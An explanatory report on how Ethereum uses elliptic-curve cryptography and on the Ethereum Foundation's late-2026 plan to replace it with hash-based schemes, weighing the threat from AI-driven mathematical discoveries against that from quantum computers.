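# The Ethereum Foundation's case that AI is a more urgent threat to its cryptography than quantum computing

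## How Ethereum uses cryptography today

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record of balances and programs that thousands of independent computers keep in agreement without a central operator. It has run without interruption since 2015, according to *A more secure Ethereum*, a page of the project's public documentation. It handles payments in its own currency, ether (ETH), and runs smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money by fixed rules. With no bank to check identities, the network relies on cryptography to establish who owns what, which votes count and whether data is genuine, and most of it is elliptic-curve cryptography. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that funds and coordinates much of Ethereum's research, spent several years preparing to protect this cryptography from quantum computers. In November it wrote that AI had become the more urgent risk (Ethereum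 Foundation, 2026).

### The network and how its rules change

The computers in the network are called nodes, and the programs they run are called clients. A full node needs both an execution client, which processes transactions and tracks balances, and a consensus client, which handles agreement on the order of blocks. Separate teams write competing versions of each. *Introduction to Ethereum governance* lists go-ethereum, Nethermind, Besu, Erigon and Reth among the execution clients, and Prysm, Lighthouse, Nimbus, Teku, Lodestar and Grandine among the consensus clients. This variety protects the network because a bug in one client doesn't necessarily stop the chain, but it also means that several teams must implement every rule change.

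Some node operators also run a validator, which requires a deposit of at least 32 ether. Validators earn ether for proposing blocks and voting on blocks proposed by others. The protocol can destroy part or all of the deposit if a validator cheats, for instance by signing two contradictory votes. Validators replaced miners in September 2022, in a change called the Merge.

Ethereum changes its rules mainly through hard forks. Each client team builds a version with the new rules, and the teams agree on when those rules will take effect, as a speaker explains in *Ethereum core governance explained*. A node still running the old software at that time falls out of consensus with the rest of the network. For the Fusaka fork, for example, operators had until 21:49 UTC on 3 December 2025 to update, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 7* (2025).

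Anyone may propose such a change by writing an Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP). The client developers discuss it on regular calls, often over months or years. If they accept it, each team implements it, and the developers try it out on test networks before setting a date for the main network. Nobody in this process can compel anybody else. Developers can decline to write the code, operators can decline to install it, and users can leave. The Ethereum Foundation's *Post-Quantum Ethereum* explicitly denies that the Foundation is a central authority or sets the protocol's direction. The Foundation may have its own reasons for describing its role so modestly, but the Federal Reserve (2024) likewise said that a change to an open blockchain's code takes effect only if node operators accept and implement it.

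In 2016, an attacker drained more than 3.6 million ETH from a smart contract called The DAO. Most of the community adopted a fork that returned the money, but nobody could make everyone adopt it. A minority kept the old rules and still runs a separate chain, Ethereum Classic. A milder case arose in autumn 2026 over Ethereum's next fork, *Glamsterdam*, which reorganises how the network builds blocks and changes many of its fees. The fork went live on one test network, Sepolia, on 6 October. The security firm ChainSecurity then found a few projects that the new fees would leave vulnerable, and the core developers postponed the launch on a second test network, Hoodi. After further consultation, they decided to keep the fork unchanged, and the Ethereum Foundation gave 15 December as the new date for Hoodi.

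### Keys, signatures and hash functions

An ordinary user's account consists of two linked numbers. The private key is a random number that the owner keeps secret. The public key is a second number, computed from the private one, that anyone may see. With the private key the owner can produce a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and that exact message. *Ethereum accounts* illustrates the need for this with three characters. If Alice could not sign her requests, Eve could broadcast an order to move 5 ETH from Alice's account to her own, and no one could tell that it had not come from Alice. (Smart contracts have accounts too, but no private keys. Their code decides what they do.)

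A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one letter of the data changes the whole fingerprint, and it should be infeasible to work back from a fingerprint to the data or to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. Ethereum's main hash function is Keccak-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints. An account's address is the last 20 bytes of the Keccak-256 hash of its public key. Ethereum also uses Keccak-256 for its record of balances and contract data, alongside another hash function, SHA2-256 (Danga, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*). The same article reports the November recommendation to build the replacement cryptography on Keccak-256.

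### The problem behind elliptic curves

It must be easy to compute a public key from its private key but infeasible to do the reverse. Ethereum gets this property from an elliptic curve, which is a set of points that satisfy an equation, with a rule for adding any two points to get a third. Adding together k copies of a point P gives another point, Q = kP. In an Ethereum account, k is the private key, P is a fixed, publicly known point, and Q is the public key.

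A small textbook curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2, shows the asymmetry when all arithmetic is done on remainders after division by 17. Starting from P = (5, 1), three doublings and one addition give 9P: 2P = (6, 3), 4P = (3, 1), 8P = (13, 7), and 8P + P = (7, 6). Someone who sees only (5, 1) and (7, 6) would have to try one multiple after another to find the 9. That is quick here because the multiples of P start to repeat after 19 steps. But secp256k1, the curve behind Ethereum accounts, has about 2²⁵⁶ points. Computing Q from k still takes only a few hundred doublings and additions, while the best general method known for ordinary computers needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to recover k from Q.

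This is the elliptic-curve problem of finding k, given P and Q = kP. Mathematicians believe the problem is hard on well-chosen curves because decades of work have produced no fast method for ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that no such method exists. *Ethereum accounts* therefore goes too far when it says that one cannot derive a private key from a public key.

A fast method does exist for quantum computers. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would find the private key k in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of the number of bits in k. On a large enough quantum computer, it would compute the private key from a visible public key, and anyone who held that private key could sign anything the owner could.

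Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack in bits of security, where n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. Each bit lost halves the attacker's work. The best known attack on the 256-bit curve used by Ethereum accounts takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, so the curve offers about 128 bits of security, not 256. A million machines, each performing a trillion steps a second, would need about 11 trillion years for 2¹²⁸ steps but only about two weeks for 2⁸⁰.

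Such figures describe the best attack known at the time, and they can fall. BN254, a curve that many applications on Ethereum use, once counted as a 128-bit curve. Improvements to an algorithm for a related problem lowered the estimate to about 102 bits, according to *BN254 security level*, a note in an audit report by the security firm Zellic. Losing 26 bits reduces the work needed for an attack by a factor of about 67 million, though at 102 bits the same machines would still have needed some 160,000 years. That estimate is now outdated too. In December 2026, the Foundation warned that BN254 should be considered insecure.

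### One payment, from wallet to final block

Suppose Alice sends Bob 1 ETH. Her wallet creates a transaction with Bob's address, the amount, the fee and a counter that stops anyone from submitting the same payment twice. It then hashes the transaction with Keccak-256 and signs the hash with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) on the curve secp256k1.

The wallet passes the transaction to a node, whose execution client checks it. Because the transaction does not include the sender's address, the client computes the public key from the signature and hashes it to get Alice's address. It then checks whether that account holds enough ether. Anyone can compute the key in the same way, so Alice's public key is visible to everyone once she has made a payment. An account that has only ever received ether shows just its address, which is a hash of the public key.

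If the checks succeed, the node sends the transaction to other nodes, where it waits to be included in a block. Ethereum's *proof-of-stake (PoS)* protocol divides time into 12-second slots and groups every 32 slots into a 6.4-minute epoch. In each slot, it picks one validator at random to propose a block. When a proposed block includes Alice's payment, the other nodes rerun the block's transactions to check that they get the same result. A committee of validators then votes for the block, and every active validator votes once per epoch.

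Validators sign these votes with a different elliptic-curve scheme, BLS, because there are hundreds of thousands of validators and nodes could not efficiently handle that many separate signatures. To sign, a validator turns the vote into a point H on a curve and multiplies it by the private key, giving kH. Two validators who sign the same vote produce k₁H and k₂H. These add up to (k₁ + k₂)H, which is a valid signature for the sum of their public keys. A node can therefore add up the signatures of a whole committee and check the single 96-byte result. The check requires a pairing, an operation that compares the hidden multipliers of points without revealing them. Only certain curves allow pairings, and Ethereum's validators use one of them, BLS12-381.

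The first block of every epoch serves as a checkpoint. When validators with at least two-thirds of all staked ether vote for the link between one checkpoint and the next, the newer checkpoint becomes "justified". The older one, if already justified, becomes final along with everything before it. Alice's payment to Bob becomes final roughly 15 minutes after it enters a block. To reverse it after that, an attacker would have to lose at least a third of all staked ether, because the protocol destroys the deposits of validators who vote for two conflicting histories. This deterrent assumes that the votes come from the validators who own the deposits, since an attacker who forged votes would be risking other people's ether.

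### Blobs and proofs

The block with Alice's payment may also refer to blobs, which are large packets of data from rollups. A rollup is a secondary network that processes transactions away from the main chain, usually for lower fees, and posts a record of them to Ethereum. It sends the record in a transaction with blobs attached. *Proto-Danksharding FAQ* explains that the same amount of data can cost much more in an ordinary transaction. Each blob contains 4,096 numbers of 32 bytes each, or 131,072 bytes, as Consensys' *Proto-danksharding* specifies. Nodes delete it after about 18 days. Settings that took effect in January 2026 allowed up to 21 blobs a block, with a target of 14.

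A KZG commitment, a short elliptic-curve fingerprint of the blob, stays in the block. The scheme treats the blob's 4,096 numbers as values of a polynomial f, a formula built from powers of x. The commitment is the curve point f(s)P, where s is a number that nobody should know. Many participants contributed randomness to a ceremony that published the points P, sP, s²P and so on. Anyone can combine these points into f(s)P without learning s, which stays secret if at least one participant discarded their share.

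Unlike a plain hash of the whole blob, the commitment lets a node check one part of the data without having the rest. Ethereum began to use this property in the Fusaka fork. The fork's main feature, PeerDAS, has nodes sample the blobs to make sure the data is available, as the Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) describes. A short KZG proof ties each sample to the commitment.

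Anyone who learned s could make different data that fits the same commitment. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* says the ceremony protects s even from a later quantum computer, provided one participant was honest. This cannot be right, and it is hard to reconcile with the same page's statement that quantum computers threaten KZG. An honest participant keeps s from leaking, but finding s from the published points P and sP is exactly the elliptic-curve problem, which a large enough quantum computer could solve.

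Some applications on Ethereum use SNARKs. A SNARK is a short proof that a computation was done correctly, and checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation. If Alice had paid Bob on a rollup that uses SNARKs, the rollup's operator would have processed their payment with many others and sent Ethereum one proof that all the new balances were right, which a smart contract would check. Other SNARKs also hide information. Users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service, deposit ether and later withdraw it to a new address by proving that they own one of the deposits without revealing which one.

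Many SNARKs rely on pairings, often on BN254, so they share the weakness of the other schemes. STARKs, a type of proof that several rollups already use, rely only on hash functions. Ethereum's own rules do not depend on any of these application proofs, so a broken proof system endangers the money in the applications that use it but not ordinary accounts.

The Foundation's post-quantum team expects a failure of Ethereum's cryptography to lead to theft and impersonation, but not to the rewriting of blocks that are already final. Some of the damage might be reversible. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, says the community could partly repair the damage from forged signatures through hard forks and new keys, whereas there is no remedy for encrypted data that an adversary stores now and reads later. Even with forged signatures, somebody would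 have to work out which transactions were genuine, and a signature forged with a stolen private key looks just like a real one.

| Cryptography in use | What it protects | What a forger could do if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA signatures on transactions | Ether and tokens in ordinary accounts | Send transactions in the owner's name and empty the account |
| BLS signatures on validators' votes | Agreement on which blocks are valid and final | Vote as other validators, stall or distort agreement on new blocks, and cost the real owners their deposits |
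| KZG commitments to blobs | The match between a block and the rollup data it refers to | Pass off altered data as the original, so that a rollup's users could no longer rely on its record |
| SNARKs that use elliptic curves, in applications | The correctness of rollup balances and private withdrawals | Prove something false, such as a right to withdraw money that the forger never deposited |

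## What the Ethereum Foundation announced in November 2026

On 23 November 2026, the Foundation published a post titled *PQAI #0: Preparing Ethereum for a post-quantum, post-AI world*. The post made defending the protocol against quantum computers and AI the Foundation's highest development priority, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The plan is to replace Ethereum's elliptic-curve cryptography with cryptography built on hash functions. Basis Desk is a news site whose software writes the articles and checks them against the original sources. Its article paraphrases the post without quoting it, so the Foundation's exact wording may differ.

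"Post-quantum" cryptography is meant to withstand quantum computers and, by analogy, "post-AI" cryptography is meant to withstand attacks that AI might discover. The Foundation had worked on the quantum problem since 2018, so "post-AI" was the newer part of the label.

### Why AI became a reason

Basis Desk mentions that AI models had begun to automatically find flaws in software that people rely on, and that AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

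Software flaws are a direct danger because an attacker who finds a bug in a client before its developers do may be able to exploit it without breaking any cryptography.

The Riemann proof matters less directly, since it gives nobody a way to break elliptic curves. In the 1930s, Helmut Hasse proved a version of the hypothesis for the kind of elliptic curves that cryptographers use, and no general attack followed. But people trust these curves because decades of attempts to find a fast attack have failed. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for much longer before AI helped to settle it, so a long record of human failure is now weaker evidence that a problem is out of reach.

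The comparison is limited because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed what most mathematicians already believed, while a fast attack on well-chosen curves would contradict their expectations and may not exist.

The two developments also call for different remedies. Moving from elliptic curves to hash functions protects Ethereum against a mathematical breakthrough, but it doesn't fix bugs in existing software. It could temporarily add more bugs, because the client teams would have to write a lot of new code. The Foundation doubled its protocol security team, which Basis Desk describes as a way to manage the risks of moving quickly.

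### What would change, and what the Foundation plans to do

The plan covers the signatures on validators' votes, the signatures that control user accounts, and the commitments to blobs, which today use BLS, ECDSA and KZG respectively. Ethereum already depends on Keccak-256, so a serious break of that hash function would be a disaster with or without the upgrade. Developers therefore argue that hash-based signatures add no untested assumption. Signatures based on lattices, a well-known alternative, would make Ethereum depend on another mathematical problem that might be easier to solve than it looks.

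Before the announcement, researchers had already written early specifications, and a first devnet was testing the changes to validators' signatures. The Foundation wanted to use the remaining client developer calls of 2026 to decide which other features to drop from the coming forks. It planned to review the timetable in January and had an internal deadline of 2029.

Basis Desk also lists some drawbacks. Hash-based signatures are larger, so developers have to check that validators on ordinary home computers can still keep up. Staking pools, which combine the deposits of many users, will need new software, as will wallets that require several signatures and any tool built around BLS. Some users will have to wait longer for features they were expecting, because the same researchers and client developers would have to work on both those features and the new signatures.

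### Did the Foundation call AI the more urgent threat?

In a headline, the news site Decrypt called AI "a more urgent threat" than quantum computing. According to Basis Desk's summary, progress in AI led the researchers to treat the ageing of Ethereum's cryptography as an "accelerated threat". This supports the weaker claim that the problem had become more urgent than before, without ranking AI above quantum computers.

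The Foundation again named both dangers in a later statement, describing its research as a response to problems that future quantum computers and AI could cause for cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026).

Justin Drake, a researcher at the Foundation, went further, saying that AI could expose weaknesses in blockchain cryptography within months, before quantum computers become useful, as reported in EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026). This is one researcher's forecast.

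The timetable is also hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the headline. If the Foundation as a whole had expected AI to break elliptic curves within months, an internal deadline of 2029 would have been far too late, though that may have been the earliest date it thought achievable. The Foundation clearly made AI a reason to hurry, but Basis Desk's summary doesn't give enough support for the claim that it ranked AI above quantum computing.

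Even in Decrypt's wording, "more urgent" describes timing, not which threat is more certain or would do more damage. The method for a quantum attack has been known since 1994, but nobody has a large enough quantum computer to run it. AI might discover an attack that runs on existing computers, though nobody has published a method that would let them break the curve behind Ethereum accounts.

### From a distant quantum threat to a reason to hurry

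The hash-based remedy is older than the argument from AI. The Ethereum Foundation's *lean ethereum* (July 2025) proposed hash-based replacements for both BLS signatures and KZG commitments. For execution clients, it proposed hash-based proofs of a block's results, mainly to save nodes the work of rerunning the transactions. The corresponding item in the November plan is new signatures for user accounts, which would protect people's money.

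In January 2026, the Foundation set up a team dedicated to post-quantum security, which it called a top strategic priority. Its stated aim was to withstand future quantum computers. It also announced $2 million in research prizes, according to The Quantum Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Elevates Post-Quantum Security to Top Strategic Priority* (2026).

In February, the Foundation published the Strawmap, a draft of Ethereum's long-term roadmap. Drake described it as a coordination tool, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Maps Out Quantum Risks as Ethereum Foundation Unveils ‘Strawmap’*. Its five main goals were post-quantum security, a faster main chain, more capacity on the main chain, more capacity on rollups, and private transfers.

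Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, identified four areas that a quantum computer would threaten, and BlockEden.xyz's *Ethereum's Quantum Defense* (2026) lists the same four: ECDSA, BLS, KZG and the SNARKs in applications. The November plan covers only the first three. It largely cannot cover application SNARKs, because each application chooses its own proof system, which its developers would have to replace. A rollup that kept its old proofs could lose its users' money even if the whole upgrade succeeded.

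In March, the Foundation opened a public website for its post-quantum work. *Ethereum Foundation Launches Post-Quantum Research Hub*, by yyctrader, reported that the Foundation presented the site as the result of eight years of research, which began with work on combining signatures using STARKs. The Foundation wrote on the site, "We do not believe a cryptographically relevant quantum computer is imminent." It wanted to start preparing anyway because changing a decentralised network takes years. *A more secure Ethereum* likewise describes the preparations as running "years ahead of any credible quantum threat".

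The Foundation's priorities reflected this unhurried view. Its protocol researchers and engineers rank their work from P0, the most important, to P3. In the second quarter of 2026, post-quantum research was one of five long-term research areas ranked P3, although it had been described in January as a top strategic priority. In *EF Protocol* (2026), a statement of 7 September, the Ethereum Foundation moved work towards a minimum level of post-quantum protection up to P1, just below keeping the existing network safe. This minimum would keep Ethereum running after a capable quantum computer arrived, but with weaker guarantees, and researchers had not yet worked out how much weaker.

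The Ethereum Foundation gave only quantum computers as the reason for this change. It wanted Ethereum to plan for a capable machine as early as 2030, though it called that assumption "deliberately aggressive" and added that such a machine might never arrive. The Foundation's deadline of December 2029 matched the ones that Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft had set for their own systems. The Foundation did not mention AI in the statement, but included it in the title of its plan eleven weeks later.

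Others had raised the issue in the meantime, and some had raised part of it earlier. In May, Buterin discussed the fear that AI would find bugs faster than defenders could fix them. He proposed formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what it should, and thought AI would help by writing both the code and the proofs (Cryptonewz, *The Protocol*, 2026). In July, the Foundation's security team described how AI agents had changed the way it sorts reports of possible flaws (Mathew, *AI Agents & Ethereum Protocol Security*, 2026). Both discussions concerned software, which can be faulty even when the cryptography is sound.

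In October, Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reported Buterin's warning that AI could weaken the systems that protect blockchains and encrypted messages. By 13 November, Ethlabs, another organisation that works on the protocol, had combined concerns about AI and quantum computing in a proposal called pqai27. Ethlabs argued that defending against quantum computers alone would address only part of the risk, according to EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026).

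The Foundation's announcement also followed talks in Mumbai at Devcon, Ethereum's main developer conference. Basis Desk reports that researchers and client developers agreed there to speed up work on Ethereum's defences. On 14 November, however, Barnabé Monnot of Ethlabs said that those involved had not agreed where pqai27 should rank among the network's priorities for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Monnot Says Ethlabs Sets pqai27 as Top 2027 Priority* (2026).

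The new reason complicates the review planned for January. In September, the Foundation had described it as a reassessment of progress in quantum computing, with help from outside experts. People who know how fast quantum hardware is improving cannot necessarily judge how soon AI might find a better attack on elliptic curves. If the review covered only hardware, the Foundation could relax the deadline even as the risk of a mathematical attack grew.

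### What the Foundation can decide by itself

The Foundation controls its own staff and money, so it could double its security team, assign its researchers to the upgrade and set itself a deadline without anyone else's approval. It had also already begun to oppose features that would compete for developers' time. In September, it said its appetite for further changes to the consensus layer in the next fork, Hegotá, was "close to zero" unless they helped with post-quantum readiness. This was advice to the other developers, who could still disagree.

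The choice of hash function was also a recommendation, which can guide the client teams' work but does not bind them. The day after *PQAI #0*, the Foundation published its researchers' case for Keccak-256, which they had compared with four other candidates, as Danga reported.

Each part of the upgrade must go through several stages before it reaches the main network. Researchers turn an idea into a formal proposal, build a prototype and try it on a devnet. Client developers then mark it as proposed, considered and finally scheduled for a fork. The Ethereum Foundation stressed that these labels reflect growing confidence and cannot replace evidence that the software works. An idea can go back to the researchers if it does badly on a devnet.

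By September, the developers had given frame transactions the last of these labels, scheduling them for Hegotá. Frame transactions would let accounts move away from their current elliptic-curve keys and adopt new kinds of signatures without a separate hard fork for each. Validators' signatures, however, can change only through a hard fork, because all nodes have to check them in the same way. The Strawmap placed the first post-quantum protections for votes, blobs and accounts two forks after Hegotá, and full protection later still.

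Consensys, which develops the Teku and Besu clients, responded quickly, saying it was preparing both for post-quantum cryptography and for attacks that use AI. But developers were still debating the technical path, according to EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026). Drake was still calling PQAI a proposed upgrade in early December.

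## Whether AI mathematics or quantum hardware will threaten elliptic curves first

The case for treating AI as the more urgent threat is that it might find a better algorithm for breaking elliptic curves. That would take only a mathematical discovery, and the algorithm might run on computers that already exist, whereas a quantum attack needs a machine that nobody has built yet, and outsiders can follow engineers' progress towards it. The argument does not depend on anyone having already found an attack.

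### How each kind of attack would arrive

Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic curves for cryptography in 1985. The best published general attack on an ordinary computer still takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve, which is why Ethereum accounts are said to have 128 bits of security. Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that any attack that uses only the rule for adding points needs about that many steps. If AI found a much faster attack, it would therefore have to exploit some other property of the curve. Nobody has publicly shown whether secp256k1 has a property that would help much.

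Only the hardware for a quantum attack is missing. Large quantum computers take years and a lot of money to build, and the companies building them publish qubit counts and roadmaps. A government might hide a machine, but it would still have to solve the same engineering problems. Defenders can therefore reasonably expect to see a series of smaller machines before one large enough to break elliptic curves.

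A mathematical attack may have no such forerunners. SIKE, an encryption scheme that used elliptic curves but relied on a different mathematical problem, had reached the fourth round of the US government's contest for post-quantum standards. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that used a theorem from 1997 to break SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE was only about a decade old, though, and mathematicians have studied the problem behind Ethereum's signatures for much longer.

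Developers may get no warning of an attack, so they should start replacing the cryptography early enough to finish before one becomes plausible. The Foundation had already reasoned this way about quantum computers in March, when it said that no capable machine was imminent but that migration would take years. AI strengthens the argument because developers can no longer expect to see a threat building up.

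However, nobody has proved that Keccak-256 is hard to reverse either, so it could also be broken unexpectedly. If the mere possibility of an unexpected break were reason enough to migrate, Ethereum could never settle on any cryptography. The case for upgrading therefore also depends on the assumption that elliptic curves are more likely to be broken than hash functions.

Elliptic curves have a rich algebraic structure, which lets validators add their signatures together but also gives mathematicians something to exploit. Shor's algorithm exploits part of it. Because the designers of hash functions try to leave no usable structure, there is good reason to think breakthroughs are more likely against elliptic curves, though this is a judgement that no theorem backs. Drake's December warning was also about networks that rely on algebraic systems, according to EconoTimes.

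### What a quantum attack would need

The basic units of a quantum computer, physical qubits, make errors so often that engineers have to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. In March 2026, Google researchers and co-authors including Drake estimated that about 1,200 logical qubits would be enough to break a 256-bit curve such as secp256k1. They expected the attack to require fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take minutes on hardware like Google's.

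Quantum computers were still far from that size at the last major announcements. In November 2025, Quantinuum presented Helios, which had 98 physical qubits. Its engineers made 48 logical qubits from them, 4% of Google's figure, and these could run only much shorter computations. In its June 2025 roadmap, IBM promised 200 logical qubits in 2029 and 2,000 in 2033. If IBM keeps to that ambitious schedule, a large enough machine would arrive in the early 2030s. In October 2026, Stone reported in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* that no quantum computer had broken Bitcoin's signatures, which use the same curve as Ethereum accounts.

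Most experts expect a quantum computer capable of breaking elliptic curves in the 2030s, according to BlockEden.xyz, while Buterin put the chance of one before 2030 at roughly 20%. Google wants to replace the cryptography in its own systems by 2029, which is not a prediction that somebody will break elliptic curves that year. *Ethereum's Ship of Theseus* (Noda, 2026) set that date beside Ethereum's as though the two were in a race. Google's date is still some evidence of when the threat might arrive, because Google builds quantum computers and knows its own progress better than outsiders do.

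Tracking hardware progress also gives an incomplete picture, because the estimated size of the machine required keeps falling. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048, another widely used public-key system, would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025, Gidney cut the estimate to under a million without assuming better hardware. For the elliptic-curve estimate, Google's researchers published a proof that they had suitable quantum circuits but withheld the circuits. Outsiders can therefore count the qubits in existing machines without knowing how few an attacker would need. AI may well find further ways to reduce that number, which would bring the quantum threat closer as well.

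### Comparing the time to migrate with the time to an attack

Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, gave a rule for this comparison. A migration is already late if the time it will take plus the time the data must stay secret is longer than the time until an attack. For signatures, the secrecy period is roughly zero, because a forged signature does harm only while the network still accepts that signature type. For hidden data, such as private payments, it could be decades.

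According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026), Drake saw a window of risk from AI in 2027 and 2028, with attacks that would run on ordinary computers. The same article gave mid-2028 as the target for Ethereum's upgrades, a year and a half before the Foundation's deadline of December 2029. The earlier date may refer to the first protections and not the whole upgrade. The table compares both upgrade dates, and an assumed two-year delay, with four possible dates for a practical attack.

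| When a practical attack appears | Upgrade finished in mid-2028 | Upgrade finished at the end of 2029 | Upgrade finished at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 1 year exposed | 2½ years exposed | 4½ years exposed |
| End of 2028 | 6 months to spare | 1 year exposed | 3 years exposed |
| End of 2030 | 2½ years to spare | 1 year to spare | 1 year exposed |
| End of 2035 | 7½ years to spare | 6 years to spare | 4 years to spare |

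The 2027 and 2028 rows correspond to Drake's window, and the 2030 row to the Foundation's planning assumption for quantum computers. The Foundation's mid-2028 deadline is early enough for that assumption but too late for Drake's window, three quarters of which would have passed even if developers met the deadline.

A warning would give Ethereum's developers time to migrate before an attack. Suppose they have done nothing so far, will start only when they see a clear sign of danger, and need three years to finish. For quantum computers, the sign might be IBM's 200-qubit machine in 2029. If the 2,000-qubit machine followed in 2033, the developers would have four years' notice and finish with a year to spare. With a mathematical attack, the first sign might be the attack itself, and Ethereum would be exposed for all three years of the migration.

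Speed has a price too. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warned that a rushed migration costs far more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose that a practical mathematical attack has the same chance of appearing each year, counting from December 2026:

| Chance of an attack each year | Chance it comes before mid-2028 | Chance it comes before the end of 2029 | Risk avoided by finishing early |
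|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 7 points |
| 20% | 28% | 49% | 20 points |

Suppose that hurrying adds a 3% risk of an equally serious failure, such as a flaw in the new signature code. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, finishing early would do more harm than good. At 5% it would be clearly worthwhile. Nobody knows the true percentages. The argument is right that the developers don't need a forecast date, but they do need a rough idea of how likely an attack is.

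### The mathematical results and the October warnings

Before December, the best reason to take such a probability seriously came from theoretical computer science. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two assumptions that researchers had relied on for decades. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

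One of the assumptions concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the familiar methods take about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. The other assumption concerns finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

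Defenders of elliptic curves have to fear this kind of surprise, in which a faster algorithm exists where experts had assumed there was none. But the gain is tiny, since n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n² on a list of a billion numbers. An equally small proportional cut in the exponent for elliptic curves would lower their security from 128 bits to about 127.95. Neither problem has any known connection with elliptic curves, so the result is evidence about AI's ability to overturn expectations and not about the curves themselves.

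The Riemann hypothesis, which the Foundation cited in its announcement, belongs to number theory, as elliptic curves do, but proving it does not make existing algorithms faster. Mathematicians had long used the hypothesis as a working assumption, so if its truth had led to a practical attack, they could have used that attack without waiting for a proof. The proof is good evidence only that AI can do deep work in number theory.

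Famous successes are also a biased sample. AI companies announce the problems their models solve, but outsiders rarely learn how often the models tried and failed. If a laboratory spent months attacking secp256k1 without success, its failure would be valuable evidence that the curve is secure, but it might never become public.

On 7 October, soon after the 3SUM result appeared, Drake warned cryptocurrency holders to "brace for the possibility" that AI would break the signatures on Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts, at worst in "months not years", as Stone reported. Buterin also gave a warning that month, but advised people not to rush to move their funds.

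Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, replied that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics had weakened. His statement fairly described what the public knew in October, and it did not directly contradict Drake, who was describing a worst case. But a lack of published attacks is less reassuring if the people who find one have reasons to keep quiet. In that case, the lack of published attacks cannot count against Drake's warning either, so the warning needs other support.

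Drake also has a stake in the upgrade. In an interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, he said he used to see the move to post-quantum cryptography as a hurdle but had come to see it as a chance for Ethereum to stand out from Bitcoin and traditional finance. He may still be right about the risk, but his stake is a reason to look for evidence from people who have nothing to gain from Ethereum's success.

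### The government's notice of 2 December

Some of that evidence came on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies added that recent advances in AI did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

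Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher, told Paoletto (2026) that such a warning from the agency was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies supported the call to speed up.

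Until then, the public debate had been about what AI might one day do to cryptography. The agencies confirmed that AI companies had found something already relevant to systems in use. They did not name the systems, and several specialists tried to identify them from the agencies' wording.

The most detailed attempt was *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He reasoned that the discovery must concern ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a leap in hardware, and the NSA had not mentioned one. He then looked at the algorithms that the NSA had told operators to search for. The list omitted RSA but included pairing-based cryptography and all elliptic curves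 for signatures or key exchange except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521.

Taken literally, the list covers both of the main curves in Ethereum's protocol, secp256k1 and BLS12-381. But the NSA presented it as examples of algorithms that its existing rules did not approve. Those rules had left out the common 256-bit curve P-256 since 2015, long before these discoveries, so the agency may have been repeating its policy. Valsorda's better evidence is the signs of haste, such as the NSA's willingness to accept key exchange that combined old and new methods, which it had previously discouraged.

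If he is right, Ethereum is in a harder position than most websites. Valsorda suggested RSA or P-384 as a stopgap for organisations that could not adopt post-quantum signatures immediately. Ethereum's ordinary accounts and validators cannot switch to either without a protocol change, and developers would then have to replace the stopgap too.

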